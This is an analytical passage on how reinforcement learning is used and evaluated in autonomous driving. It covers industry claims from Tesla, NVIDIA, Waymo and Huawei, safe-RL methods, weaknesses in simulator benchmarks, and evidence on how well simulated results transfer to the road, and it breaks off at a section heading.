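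Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as a Level 2 feature, and the driver must watch the road at all times. AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records chief executive Elon Musk telling investors in October 2025 that the company had a "world simulator for reinforcement learning" whose generated video looked exactly like real video. Visual likeness is a weak test of such a simulator, because a policy learns from what happens after it acts. The simulated cars also have to brake, swerve and give way as real ones would.

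Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* reproduces release notes from 2026 that are more specific about how Tesla uses reinforcement learning. Tesla wrote that it had upgraded the reinforcement learning stage of training. To improve the handling of small animals, it concentrated on harder examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety". For complicated traffic lights, it trained on hard cases from customers' cars. Tesla did not publish the new rewards or a before-and-after failure rate.

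Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission in support of European approval, describes the network as learning to imitate good human driving. The two accounts are compatible if Tesla trains first by imitation and then by reinforcement. But a regulator who read only the description in *Article 39* would learn little about what Tesla rewards.

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in early 2026 that it had no safety driver, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, he later said that the robotaxis use the same software that customers would receive in version 15. Customers' cars would still have to join Tesla's mapped service areas and fleet management before they could run without a driver. Nearly identical software can therefore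 be a Level 2 feature in a customer's car and part of a driverless service in a robotaxi.

### NVIDIA's open training tools

The chip company NVIDIA publishes tools for other developers rather than running a fleet. Its Alpamayo platform includes driving models, a simulator called AlpaSim and a reinforcement learning framework called AlpaGym. NVIDIA (2026) presents the platform as a basis for robotaxis and other Level 4 vehicles, so whether a human must supervise the car depends on what a developer builds.

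A guide from NVIDIA shows how to post-train a driving model with 10 billion parameters in closed loop. The developer then exports the policy and tests it on scenes kept out of training. The guide also prints an example reward, which the production systems' accounts lack:

reward = 1 × progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

If progress counts as 1 for a completed scene, a collision cancels the reward from ten completed scenes. Driving would then be worth more than standing still even for a policy that crashed in one scene out of eleven, based on the break-even calculation in the previous section and ignoring the small distance term. NVIDIA calls the reward intentionally simple and advises developers to add terms for the failures they observe. *AlpaGym*'s project page describes the framework as in early development. The guide shows how to run the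 training but contains no safety results for a car.

### What the road record can be credited to

A crash rate measures the safety of the whole vehicle and the service around it. Suppose a policy proposes u dangerous paths per mile, and the checks after it miss a fraction m of them. If every missed path led to a crash, the crash rate would be u × m per mile. With a policy that proposes one dangerous path every 10,000 miles and checks that miss one in 1,000, the car would crash once every 10 million miles. It would crash just as often with a policy that is a hundred times safer, proposing one dangerous path every million miles, if the checks missed one in ten.

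In Waymo's case, the layers around the policy include the validation layer, three kinds of sensor, detailed maps and the choice of where to operate. In a Level 2 car, they also include the driver. Tesla argues in its European submission that the safety of FSD depends on driver monitoring, driver education and human takeovers as well as on how well the system performs manoeuvres. This argument helps Tesla's application by making individual software errors count for less, but it also means that the collision rates in the same submission cannot establish how safely the network would drive alone.

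Changes over time are just as difficult to attribute. Tesla's version 14.3 upgraded the reinforcement learning stage, replaced the network that processes camera images and cut reaction time by 20 per cent through a rewritten compiler, so any improvement could have come from any of the three. For version 15, Tesla claimed a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company had not defined a critical intervention or stated the baseline. In the release notes, Tesla credits a new image-processing network, trained on millions of internet videos, rather than reinforcement learning. Momenta's filing does not separate R6 from earlier models in its total of more than 13 billion kilometres of driving, and at least 300,000 cars had the company's city driving system before R6 reached production.

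The most direct way to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning would be to test the same vehicle with its driving policy from before and after that training stage, changing nothing else. Huawei's post-training experiment, discussed with the later studies of transfer to the road, is relevant here. Waymo, Momenta and Tesla have not published such a comparison for their production systems, or the rewards used to train them. Waymo's researchers have described rewards for experimental policies, including the one in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, but the company may use different ones in service. Waymo has also not published how often its validation layer rejects a trajectory. That figure, together with the number of rejections that were false alarms, would show how much of the safety comes from the validation layer.

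### One model in several roles

Building the Driver, Simulator and Critic from one foundation model creates a risk that all three will make the same mistake. If the model represents a flooded road as an ordinary wet one, the Driver may drive into the water, the Simulator may show the car coming out the other side, and the Critic may not flag an error. Reinforcement learning would then reward the Driver for driving into the flood.

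The Driver and the Critic might each miss 1 per cent of some kind of hazard. Both would then miss the same hazard once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, and once in 100 if their errors always coincided. This is a concern about the design, and Waymo has not published any measurement of how often the errors coincide.

Waymo regards the shared model as an advantage because improvements to it can benefit all three systems. It says it uses a separate Critic because the Driver would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". Training the Critic separately for a different task should remove some shared errors. The Critic can also review a drive on the road afterwards, when its consequences have been recorded, and Waymo uses reports from riders and communities too. These safeguards work best for mistakes that have already had visible consequences on the road, and less well for hazards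 the fleet has never met, which is where Waymo most needs simulation.

The other safeguard is the validation layer, which Waymo calls independent. But the layer needs the positions of other road users to check a trajectory. Waymo says that the foundation model's list of objects and road features makes validation in the car possible, and that the model's decoder produces signals for validation. If the layer relies on that list, it cannot account for a pedestrian the list omits. The layer would give stronger protection if it processed the sensor data itself, but Waymo does not specify whether it does.

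Other companies combine roles in similar ways. NVIDIA promotes one Alpamayo model as a teacher for policies, a critic for evaluating them and a source of training data, so that developers don't have to maintain a separate model for each role. Momenta uses one world model for pre-training, simulation and reinforcement learning, though it reports that its simulated evaluations broadly agree with its road tests. In Tesla's version 15, the network that drives the car also generates the picture of the surroundings on the central screen. If the network fails to detect an object, the object may also be missing from the screen, and a supervising driver has to notice it through the windscreen.

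### The dispute over end-to-end networks

In a pure *end-to-end* system, one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Waymo argues that it is hard to see how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates, but he gave no figures. Axios observes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with a long head start over newer rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi.

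Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises Elluswamy's case for a single network, which is that training can adjust every part of it at once, from the camera input to the steering. He also argues that many driving decisions are too subtle to write down. A car may have to choose between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and a network can learn that judgement from human drivers. Separate modules may discard the details that such a choice depends on. Tesla says it has tools for inspecting its network, including one that reconstructs the scene in 3D.

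Waymo's and Tesla's designs are more similar than the argument suggests. Like Tesla, Waymo trains its model end to end, and the model's parts pass along learned numerical summaries as well as the readable list of objects. Another component can use the list to reject a path that crosses a known pedestrian, but the list does not fully explain the Driver's choice, because the Driver may have acted on information that is only in the summaries. Similarly, Tesla's 3D reconstruction may show what the network detected without showing why the car turned.

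The disagreement is therefore about whether an outside check on intermediate outputs prevents more crashes than it causes through needless braking or lost detail. Tesla's driverless service in Austin shows that a company can deploy an end-to-end system without a safety driver, but it does not show that the system is as safe as one with such a check. Testing this would require running the same policy with and without the check, on the same roads or in a simulator that both sides accept.

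## Results on simulated driving benchmarks

Companies publish little about what reinforcement learning adds to their cars, so most measured results come from simulators that any researcher can use. These simulators differ in what the policy receives as input and in how other road users behave, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

### What each environment simulates

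The simplest tests have no roads, lanes, traffic rules or drivers. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran 16 safe-learning algorithms on 54 small tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons. A robot commits a safety violation when it enters a marked hazard, touches a pillar or knocks a vase. This tests whether an algorithm can keep violations low while still doing the task.

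MetaDrive simulates driving in traffic. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the policy receives numbers describing the car, its route and the distances to nearby objects, so it never has to recognise a pedestrian in an image.

CARLA models suspension and tyre friction and generates camera, lidar and radar data at every step, so the policy's actions affect the data it receives next, but the streets are computer graphics. For developers who start with imitation learning, Bench2Drive provides 2 million labelled frames from 12 CARLA towns in 23 kinds of weather, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

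nuPlan is built from recorded traffic, and gives the planner the positions of other road users instead of sensor data. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveAnchor*, describe its two modes. In non-reactive mode, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. In reactive mode, a simple car-following rule controls them. NAVSIM uses real camera images but asks for only one four-second plan. Its second version adds restarts from displaced positions to test recovery. Even so, as Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, point out, the policy never gets to revise its plan.

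Newer simulators such as HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey test repeated decisions in real scenes. They reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render what the cameras would have seen if the car had moved differently. The realism is mostly visual. According to *Lao Siji*, other road users in the public AlpaSim challenge replay their recorded movements, so they don't brake for the test car. HUGSIM scores the path the policy predicted, which may differ from the path the car drove. Rendering is also slow. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured 1,150 milliseconds of computing per step in AlpaSim with a large driving model, and 463 milliseconds after speeding the model up.

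### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method combines the reward J(π), the expected cost J_C(π) and the budget d of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) into a single number for the algorithm to increase:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy drives in the simulator, and the program stores the states, actions, rewards and costs.
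2. Two networks, called critics, learn to predict the future reward Q and the future cost Q_C that follow from each action.
3. The program adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher Q − λQ_C.
4. The program changes the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's cost is over budget. When the cost is under budget, λ can fall to zero, and training then maximizes reward alone. λ settles at a positive value only when the cost equals the budget, so a policy trained this way tends to use its whole budget if unsafe driving earns more reward.

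The multiplier, λ, has to change more slowly than the policy, or it will respond to behaviour the policy has already dropped. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 0.0003 for the policy and 0.00001 for the multiplier, which started at zero. With a cost of 2.1 and a budget of 0.1, each update adds 0.00002 to λ. At that rate, it would take 50,000 updates for a unit of cost to matter as much as a unit of reward. The delay also causes overshooting, because the multiplier keeps rising until the cost is within budget. By then it may be high enough to make the policy too cautious, and when the multiplier falls again, the cost goes back up. Zhang and colleagues saw these oscillations and found the results sensitive to the multiplier's step size.

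The paper proposing Exact Penalty Optimization compares five methods on MetaDrive with twice the usual traffic, training each one five times. Safety Layer corrects each action using a rough estimate of the next step's cost. Recovery RL switches to a second, cautious policy when the predicted risk is high. Feasible Actor-Critic uses a network to set a separate multiplier for each state instead of a single one for all states. Exact Penalty Optimization applies a fixed weight to any predicted cost above the budget.

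| Method | Trips completed | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 73% ± 5 | 12.9 ± 1.1 |
| Recovery RL | 78% ± 6 | 14.2 ± 1.9 |
| Lagrangian | 74% ± 5 | 9.2 ± 4.9 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% ± 4 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 73% ± 5 | 4.3 ± 0.7 |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The range for the Lagrangian method is more than half its average cost, so a single training run could have made it look much better or worse than it was. Feasible Actor-Critic had the lowest cost and completed the fewest trips.

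All these costs are well above the budget of 0.1 that four of the methods used, but the table reports undiscounted costs, while the budget limits discounted cost. A policy with 3.3 unsafe steps per trip could still meet the budget if those steps came late enough in the trip, because discounting gives later steps less weight.

### Fixed penalties and learned world models

With λ held constant, the Lagrangian objective is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. A designer who fixes this penalty finds out only after training how much unsafe driving results, whereas the Lagrangian method lets the designer set the tolerated cost and adjusts λ during training to try to meet that limit.

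Exact Penalty Optimization relies on a theorem that a fixed penalty weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem if it is at least as large as the best multiplier, but nobody knows that multiplier in advance. In the experiments, a weight that was too small could leave the cost high, while sufficiently large weights produced almost identical learning curves. Zhang and colleagues recommend a weight above 5 for their two test tasks and their scale of reward.

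The world model in *SafeDreamer* predicts what happens after each action, along with the action's reward and cost. The policy can then train on 15-step sequences generated by the model. Another version uses the model to plan while acting. It generates about 500 sequences of actions and discards those with a predicted cost above the limit. It then searches around the remaining sequences with the highest predicted reward, repeats this six times and carries out the first action of the result. If too few sequences are within the limit, it looks for the lowest cost instead.

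Both versions can avoid some real mistakes by simulating them in a world model first, but only if the model predicts danger correctly. For camera-based tasks, *SafeDreamer* set the cost limit at 2.0 instead of zero because the model predicted small costs even in completely safe situations. With a limit of zero, the planner could have rejected every option. Delavari and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the CARLA studies they reviewed used methods that learn without a world model.

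### An episode cost of 2.2

The MetaDrive policy that *SafeDreamer* called safe reached its destination in all ten test drives, with an average cost of 2.2 per drive. A standard algorithm that included penalties in the reward arrived 72 per cent of the time, with a cost of 14.1. *SafeDreamer* describes its policy waiting for dense traffic to clear before moving on.

MetaDrive adds one unit of cost for each unsafe time step, so an average cost of 2.2 over ten drives means 22 unsafe steps in total. Every drive might have included a brief scrape, or a few drives might have included long ones. The average doesn't show which of these happened, how fast the car was going, or what it hit. "Safe" here meant a much lower cost than the alternative, though not the zero that a drive without violations would score.

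The policy was also trained and tested on the same road, with other vehicles starting in random positions. It could have learned where that road bends and narrows without learning to handle bends in general. Even on that road, ten arrivals out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The cost of 2.2 is also not directly comparable with the 3.3 in the table, because Zhang and colleagues had doubled the traffic.

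### Self-play

In *self-play*, copies of the policy control all the vehicles in the simulator, so each one learns among others that are also improving. The method needs no recordings of human driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in Gigaflow, a fast simulator. They reported an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

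At an assumed average of 40 km/h, 17.5 years of driving is about 6 million km. American drivers in 2013 covered roughly a third of that distance for each reported injury. But the simulator supplied the positions of other vehicles, so the figure excludes accidents that would start with a camera missing something. The result is evidence that a policy can learn to drive in traffic very reliably when it is given those positions.

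*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cameras. Drawing realistic images would have been too slow, so the researchers' simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. It can process 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. A small "teacher" policy is first trained by reinforcement learning, using exact positions instead of images. Its reward weights change at random between drives, which produces both cautious and aggressive drivers. A larger "student" policy then drives every car using images of the box world, while the teacher computes the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches. The researchers then retrain only the part of the student that processes images, so it can handle real camera data.

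On HUGSIM, this student averaged 38.5 out of 100. The same network scored 35.7 when trained on human driving, or 38.1 with extra simulated data. On medium scenes, the self-play student scored 51.9, compared with 34.6 for the network trained only on human recordings, but on the most extreme scenes it scored 21.6, compared with 32.5. Self-play can therefore replace human examples at about the same overall standard, though it did worse in the most extreme scenes, where robustness should matter most.

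*DriveZero* (2026) reports that a planner trained by reinforcement learning and given exact object positions scored 95.8 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. The paper describes the planner's safety as near-human and attributes its lead to progress, which rose from 87.5 to 91.5. The planner's no-collision score was 99.8 per cent. If every lost point was a full at-fault collision, the planner caused one in every 500 four-second plans, or about one per 33 minutes of driving. The rate on a road could be lower, because recorded traffic cannot swerve or brake to prevent a collision. Still, a policy can beat the human score on this benchmark while colliding far more often than a human driver would.

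### Reinforcement post-training in 2026

Two papers from 2026 compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned by imitation, using camera images and text as input. They froze it and trained a small extra network to adjust its planned speed and its path at four points ahead. The reward was progress along the route, reduced for minor infractions. A collision, a red-light violation or a missed stop sign ended the drive with a penalty. Training used 64 copies of CARLA and 100 million samples, and took about six days.

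The hardest test, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with between 5 and 21 dangerous situations. The model completed none of them without an infraction before reinforcement learning and nine (25 per cent) afterwards, and its driving score rose from 18.4 to 39.9. To complete 25 per cent of routes with 13 equally difficult situations, a policy would need to succeed in each situation about 90 per cent of the time, so the policy had become competent at many of the individual situations.

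The amount of training mattered as much as the method. With 10 million samples and smaller batches, the driving score was 12.7, lower than before reinforcement learning. A research group with less computing power could have run the same experiment and concluded that reinforcement learning does not help.

On Bench2Drive, CLEAR completed 69.5 per cent of routes, the highest success rate in its paper's comparison. HiP-AD reached 69.1 per cent and SimLingo 67.3. CLEAR's lead over HiP-AD is less than one route out of 220. If the routes were a random sample, the margin of error on a rate near 70 per cent would be about six percentage points either way. The comparison omits TFv6, a strong recent model, so the best published rate may be higher.

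Reinforcement learning had a much smaller effect on this benchmark than on longest6 v2. SimLingo learned by imitation, and one version of CLEAR started from a model of the same design and size. That version succeeded on 68.2 per cent of routes, about two routes more than SimLingo. The overall success rate hides larger differences in particular skills. CLEAR did better than SimLingo at giving way (69.0 per cent, against 53.3) and overtaking (66.0, against 57.0), but worse with traffic signs (67.9, against 82.5) and emergency braking (83.4, against 88.3). Shi and colleagues do not explain the lower scores. The two models may also have differed in other details of training, so the reward may not be the cause of these differences.

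*DriveAnchor*, from the delivery company Meituan, shows a similar gap between a targeted measure and an overall one. Its planner generates thousands of candidate paths, and a separate selector chooses one. The reward depends on how far the car would get along a candidate path before hitting a fixed obstacle or the edge of the road. On 10,000 internal scenes, training with this reward cut the share of candidates with such a collision in the first four seconds from 27.2 to 2.9 per cent, and over the full eight-second plan from 56.5 to 7.2 per cent.

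On nuPlan, where the score reflects only the path the car follows, the average rose from 74.27 to 74.74. Scores improved on the harder set of scenes and fell slightly on the ordinary set. The nuPlan model and data differed from the internal ones, but a small gain would be expected if the selector already rejects most colliding paths, because better candidates then help only when it would otherwise have chosen a bad path or had no good one to choose from. The reward also ignored moving vehicles. Yan and colleagues tested one sample of scenes for each setting and call for larger and repeated samples.

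Large gains are also possible without reinforcement learning. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) kept imitation for the path but trained the model to judge whether each possible speed was safe. This raised the Bench2Drive driving scores of two older models, UniAD and VAD, by 28.5 and 32.7 points without trial and error in a simulator.

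### What a score can leave out

*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the AlpaSim challenge, a model that chooses among 8,192 fixed paths. The model learned to score each path for collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress and similarity to human driving. Reinforcement learning in AlpaSim then rewarded progress along the route and penalised collisions and leaving the road. Neither the scoring labels nor the reward includes the state of traffic lights, and *AXE* warns that the model can drive through a red light.

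The model may often stop at red lights anyway, because the human drivers it imitated did. But nothing in its training distinguishes stopping for a light from stopping for the car in front. At an empty junction, a path through a red light scores well for progress and has no predicted collision. A leaderboard would reveal the problem only if it counted red-light violations and included scenes where the self-driving car reached the light first.

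Lim and colleagues also disclose that the model cannot make tight U-turns, because none of its 8,192 paths contains one, and that its collision filter can miss vehicles approaching from behind. AlpaSim ranks entries by ability, which it estimates from their results using a statistical method from educational testing. The ranking does not give a failure rate or describe failures such as these.

Traffic lights were left out because of the choice of labels. The speed-scoring model from Aghajanzadeh and colleagues has separate outputs for collisions, red lights and stop signs. For a light, training uses the deceleration the car would need to stop at the line, v²/(2d), where v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the line. At 50 km/h and 30 metres, this is 3.2 m/s². The score for a speed falls as the required deceleration rises, reaching zero at a set maximum deceleration.

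Benchmark software can also do part of the driving. Most models output a path, and a controller turns it into steering. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often steered towards the next point on the route instead of following the model's path. In some situations it did so in more than half of all frames. When they turned this feature off and retested two models on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate fell from 30 per cent to zero. VAD's score barely changed.

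They also tested a program that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route. It scored 48.6, within five points of both models, so on those ten routes the benchmark could hardly distinguish two well-known driving models from this program. The comfort score was also flawed because it graded each second separately. A car got a perfect score for every second it stood still, so the models that got stuck most often ranked as the most comfortable.

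### Repeated runs and repeated routes

Chance affects benchmark results in both training and testing. Training starts from random settings and depends on random exploration, so researchers repeat it with several random seeds. Zhang and colleagues used five seeds, as did *SafeDreamer*. CLEAR's tables give single figures without a spread, which is common for large models that take days to train. Five runs at CLEAR's scale would have taken a month on the same hardware.

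A trained policy can also drive the same route differently each time. The speed-scoring paper repeated one hard-braking route three times with two expert drivers for CARLA. The rule-based expert drove at exactly the same speeds each time. Think2Drive, trained by reinforcement learning, braked at noticeably different places, and its speed varied between runs by an average of 3 m/s (11 km/h). One route is not enough to show that learned policies are generally less consistent. But a policy that varies this much could pass a route once and fail it on the next attempt, so a single pass is weak evidence of reliability.

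Small, familiar test sets also make scores less reliable. Developers often use ten Bench2Drive routes for quick comparisons, so one route changes the success rate by ten percentage points. The full set of 220 routes covers only about 33 km. When developers repeatedly test on the same public routes and keep the versions that score best, they select for performance on those routes, even if no model trains on them. The AlpaSim challenge reduces this risk by ranking entries on a private leaderboard.

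### What fixed scenes are good for

A fixed set of scenes is much better for comparing two versions of a system than for estimating how often either will crash. On the road, two versions meet different traffic and weather, but in a simulator researchers can give both the same situations and change one component. The discovery about UniAD's steering depended on such a comparison, in which only a controller setting changed. Other groups can also check the result. *Lao Siji* reran another team's published model and got per-scene scores within 0.014 of the originals on average.

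The same property makes benchmarks useful for *regression testing*, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. Yan and colleagues ran DriveAnchor through 21,082 internal test cases before and after reinforcement learning, and it passed 215 more of them afterwards. An improvement of that size, about 1 percentage point, would take a great deal of driving to detect on the road. Because 215 is a net figure, some cases that used to pass may now fail. If 400 cases went from fail to pass, for example, then 185 went from pass to fail, and a developer can replay each of those to find out what the update broke.

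## Studies of whether simulated results hold on the road

The *simulation-to-road gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in a simulator and in traffic. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) name two ways this gap can mislead developers. The first is false confidence, when the simulator is easier than the road and some failures that would happen in traffic never appear. The second is false alarms, when the simulator has errors of its own and engineers may spend time fixing faults that the real car doesn't have.

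Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real roads. About three quarters aimed to reduce it, for example with more lifelike sensor data or traffic. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Wang and colleagues examined whether two benchmarks, Bench2Drive and NAVSIM, rank models in the same order. Bench2Drive takes hours per model, so developers could rely on the quicker NAVSIM if the rankings matched. The researchers found eight models with published results on both benchmarks and calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

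| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| Total PDM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

In a separate comparison of seven models, driving scores had no reliable relation to an older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

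The low figure for collisions is partly due to a *ceiling effect*, meaning that nearly all the scores are close to the maximum. The collision scores ran from 97.8 to 99.5, and six of the eight models fell between 98.1 and 98.6. NAVSIM's usual test set has 12,146 scenes, so that half-point range is about 60 scenes. Progress scores varied more, from 78.7 to 91.3. The models' collision scores are too similar to show whether avoiding collisions matters as much as making progress.

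Eight models are also too few to rank the measures. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent range is −0.37 to 0.88 for the collision correlation and 0.30 to 0.97 for the progress correlation, and these ranges mostly overlap. Much of the difference between the two correlations is due to one model, SafeDrive, which had the best NAVSIM results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision but ranked only fifth on Bench2Drive. Without it, the collision correlation would be about 0.67.

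Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive is too cautious and loses points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly. Their own data make this doubtful, because the scores come from the version of Bench2Drive that reports speed separately, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the models that beat it on Bench2Drive. Chance may partly explain SafeDrive's lower score on Bench2Drive, since most published scores come from single runs and a model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. The models also differ in their cameras, network size and training data.

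*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that when tests covered more CARLA towns, open-loop errors predicted closed-loop results even less well than earlier studies had found. Giving extra weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13 per cent. The researchers also checked the pattern on a small physical vehicle, which Wang and colleagues did not do. The correlation of 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found compares one simulation with another, so a model could do well on both and still misjudge a real driver who hesitates at a junction.

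### World Engine's post-training

In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested one post-training method first on a public benchmark and then in a production car. The team included researchers from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers train a policy to imitate recorded human driving. They then run it on the recordings and keep the scenes in which its planned path would hit something or leave the road.
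2. They rebuild each of these scenes with Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of small coloured blobs fitted to camera and lidar data. Cars and pedestrians are separate from the background, so the software can move them and draw the view from a new position.
3. A generative model varies the traffic. It may shift the destinations of nearby road users by up to a metre. It may also give one neighbouring vehicle a destination very close to the test car's own, which can make that vehicle cut in.
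4. The policy drives in the resulting scenes, and reinforcement learning adjusts it.

The last step also limits how far the policy can move from the original one. The researchers maximise

E[ R − β Σ KL( π(·|oₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|oₜ) ) ]

where R is the total reward for a drive, π is the new policy, π_ref is the original imitation policy and oₜ is what the car observes at step t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they give to each action, and β sets the penalty for differing. The reward closely follows the PDM score. The researchers also mix in ordinary recorded driving, so that a policy practising emergencies doesn't forget how to drive normally.

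The benchmark consists of 288 rare scenes from nuPlan recordings kept out of training, of a kind in which policies tend to fail. Each lasts four seconds, and the car succeeds if it hits nothing and stays on the road. The table compares the full method with simpler ones. Success and progress are measured on the rare scenes, and the last column is the open-loop PDM score on ordinary scenes.

| Training after imitation | Success | Progress | Ordinary scenes |
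|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 85.6 |
| More imitation, recorded rare scenes | 74.5% | 47.6 | 87.5 |
| Reinforcement, recorded common scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 87.7 |
| Reinforcement, recorded rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 88.5 |
| Reinforcement, replays of synthetic rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| Reinforcement, driving in rebuilt rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 88.5 |
| Full method, with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 89.0 |

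The full method cut failures from about 76 of the 288 scenes to 32, far more than chance would explain. Testing on scenes where policies tend to fail can make any new policy look better than it is, because some of those failures would not recur anyway. But further training on recorded rare scenes barely changed the success rate, so the synthetic scenes probably produced the gain.

Success rate alone can be misleading in such a short test, because a car that brakes hard and stays still for four seconds will often pass. The policy trained on synthetic replays raised its success rate to 87.2 per cent, but its progress fell by almost a third and it became worse at ordinary driving. The full method kept progress at about its original level. But adding generated traffic to the rebuilt scenes raised success by 11 points and lowered progress by 9, so part of the final gain may come from more cautious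 driving.

Li and colleagues say their method matched the effect of about 14 times as much recorded driving. This figure is an extrapolation, because the policy they improved had learned from about 50,000 scenes and the largest training set they tried had 103,000, only about twice as many.

The researchers also trained and tested the policy in the same simulator, so it could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, which would not help on a road. They report that the images get worse when the car moves far from the recorded path, and that generated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than vehicles. The method can find only the types of failure that appear in recordings. Repeating the whole process tended to make their small model unstable.

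### Huawei's tests in simulation and in Shanghai

The team next applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which is in more than a million vehicles. The original policy had learned from about 80,000 hours of driving in over 100 cities. The team post-trained it on one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. In the simulated tests, the policy ran on the computer used in the car while a simulator supplied the sensor data. Each scenario lasted about 20 seconds.

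Collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5 per cent over 643 rare cases. In another 1,206 rare cases, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8 per cent and collisions at junctions by 24.1 per cent. In 10,986 common cases, collisions fell by 13.2 per cent with moving objects and by 20.0 per cent with stationary ones. Li and colleagues' project page gives 45.5 per cent as the reduction in collisions generally, but that figure is the largest of these and applies only to cut-ins.

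The researchers give percentages without the number of collisions. A fall from 11 collisions to 6 could easily be chance and a fall from 110 to 60 almost certainly would not be, but both are reductions of 45.5 per cent. Every measure they reported improved, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the measures are not independent because they all compare the same two policies.

The road test took place in Shanghai with an AITO M9, a production car. It included two daytime runs of about 65 km each, mainly on urban motorways and elevated roads, and a night run of about 70 km on town and residential roads. The post-trained policy completed all 200 km without a disengagement. The original policy needed one safety-critical intervention, when a driver in the next lane began to merge in front of the car. The policy did not respond to the merge and tried to accelerate, and the other driver had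 to abandon the lane change.

By the 3/n bound used earlier for fatal crashes, 200 km without a disengagement is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 67 km. One intervention against none also cannot separate the two policies. If both needed interventions equally often, a single intervention would still fall to the original policy half the time. Over equal distances, the original would need at least five interventions against none before the chance of such a one-sided result dropped below 5 per cent:

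(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3 per cent.

If the original policy needs one intervention every 200 km, this would take about 1,000 km of driving with each policy, even if the new one never failed. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real reduction of 45 per cent, each policy would have to drive about 12,000 km, and the original would need around 60 interventions over that distance.

The road test does rule out the possibility that the policy transferred very poorly from simulation to the road. If practice in generated scenes had left the policy needing an intervention every 20 km on average, the chance of completing 200 km without one would have been e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The result also reflects the policy more directly than most fleet records do, because the policy's output passed through only a light control module before reaching the car's steering, brakes and motor.

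The Huawei tests changed only the policy in the same car, a kind of before-and-after comparison that Waymo, Momenta and Tesla have not published. But post-training included new generated data as well as reinforcement learning, and the tests do not separate their effects.

The incident shows that the original policy would have been unsafe without a supervising driver. The post-trained policy slowed smoothly in a similar but not identical situation, since nobody can repeat the same merge in live traffic. The researchers conclude that the simulated safety gains transferred to the road. The road test is consistent with that conclusion but much too short to establish it. The researchers also could not rule out that the training data included recordings of the test routes, although the particular encounters with other drivers were new.

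### Adapting a released model to another car

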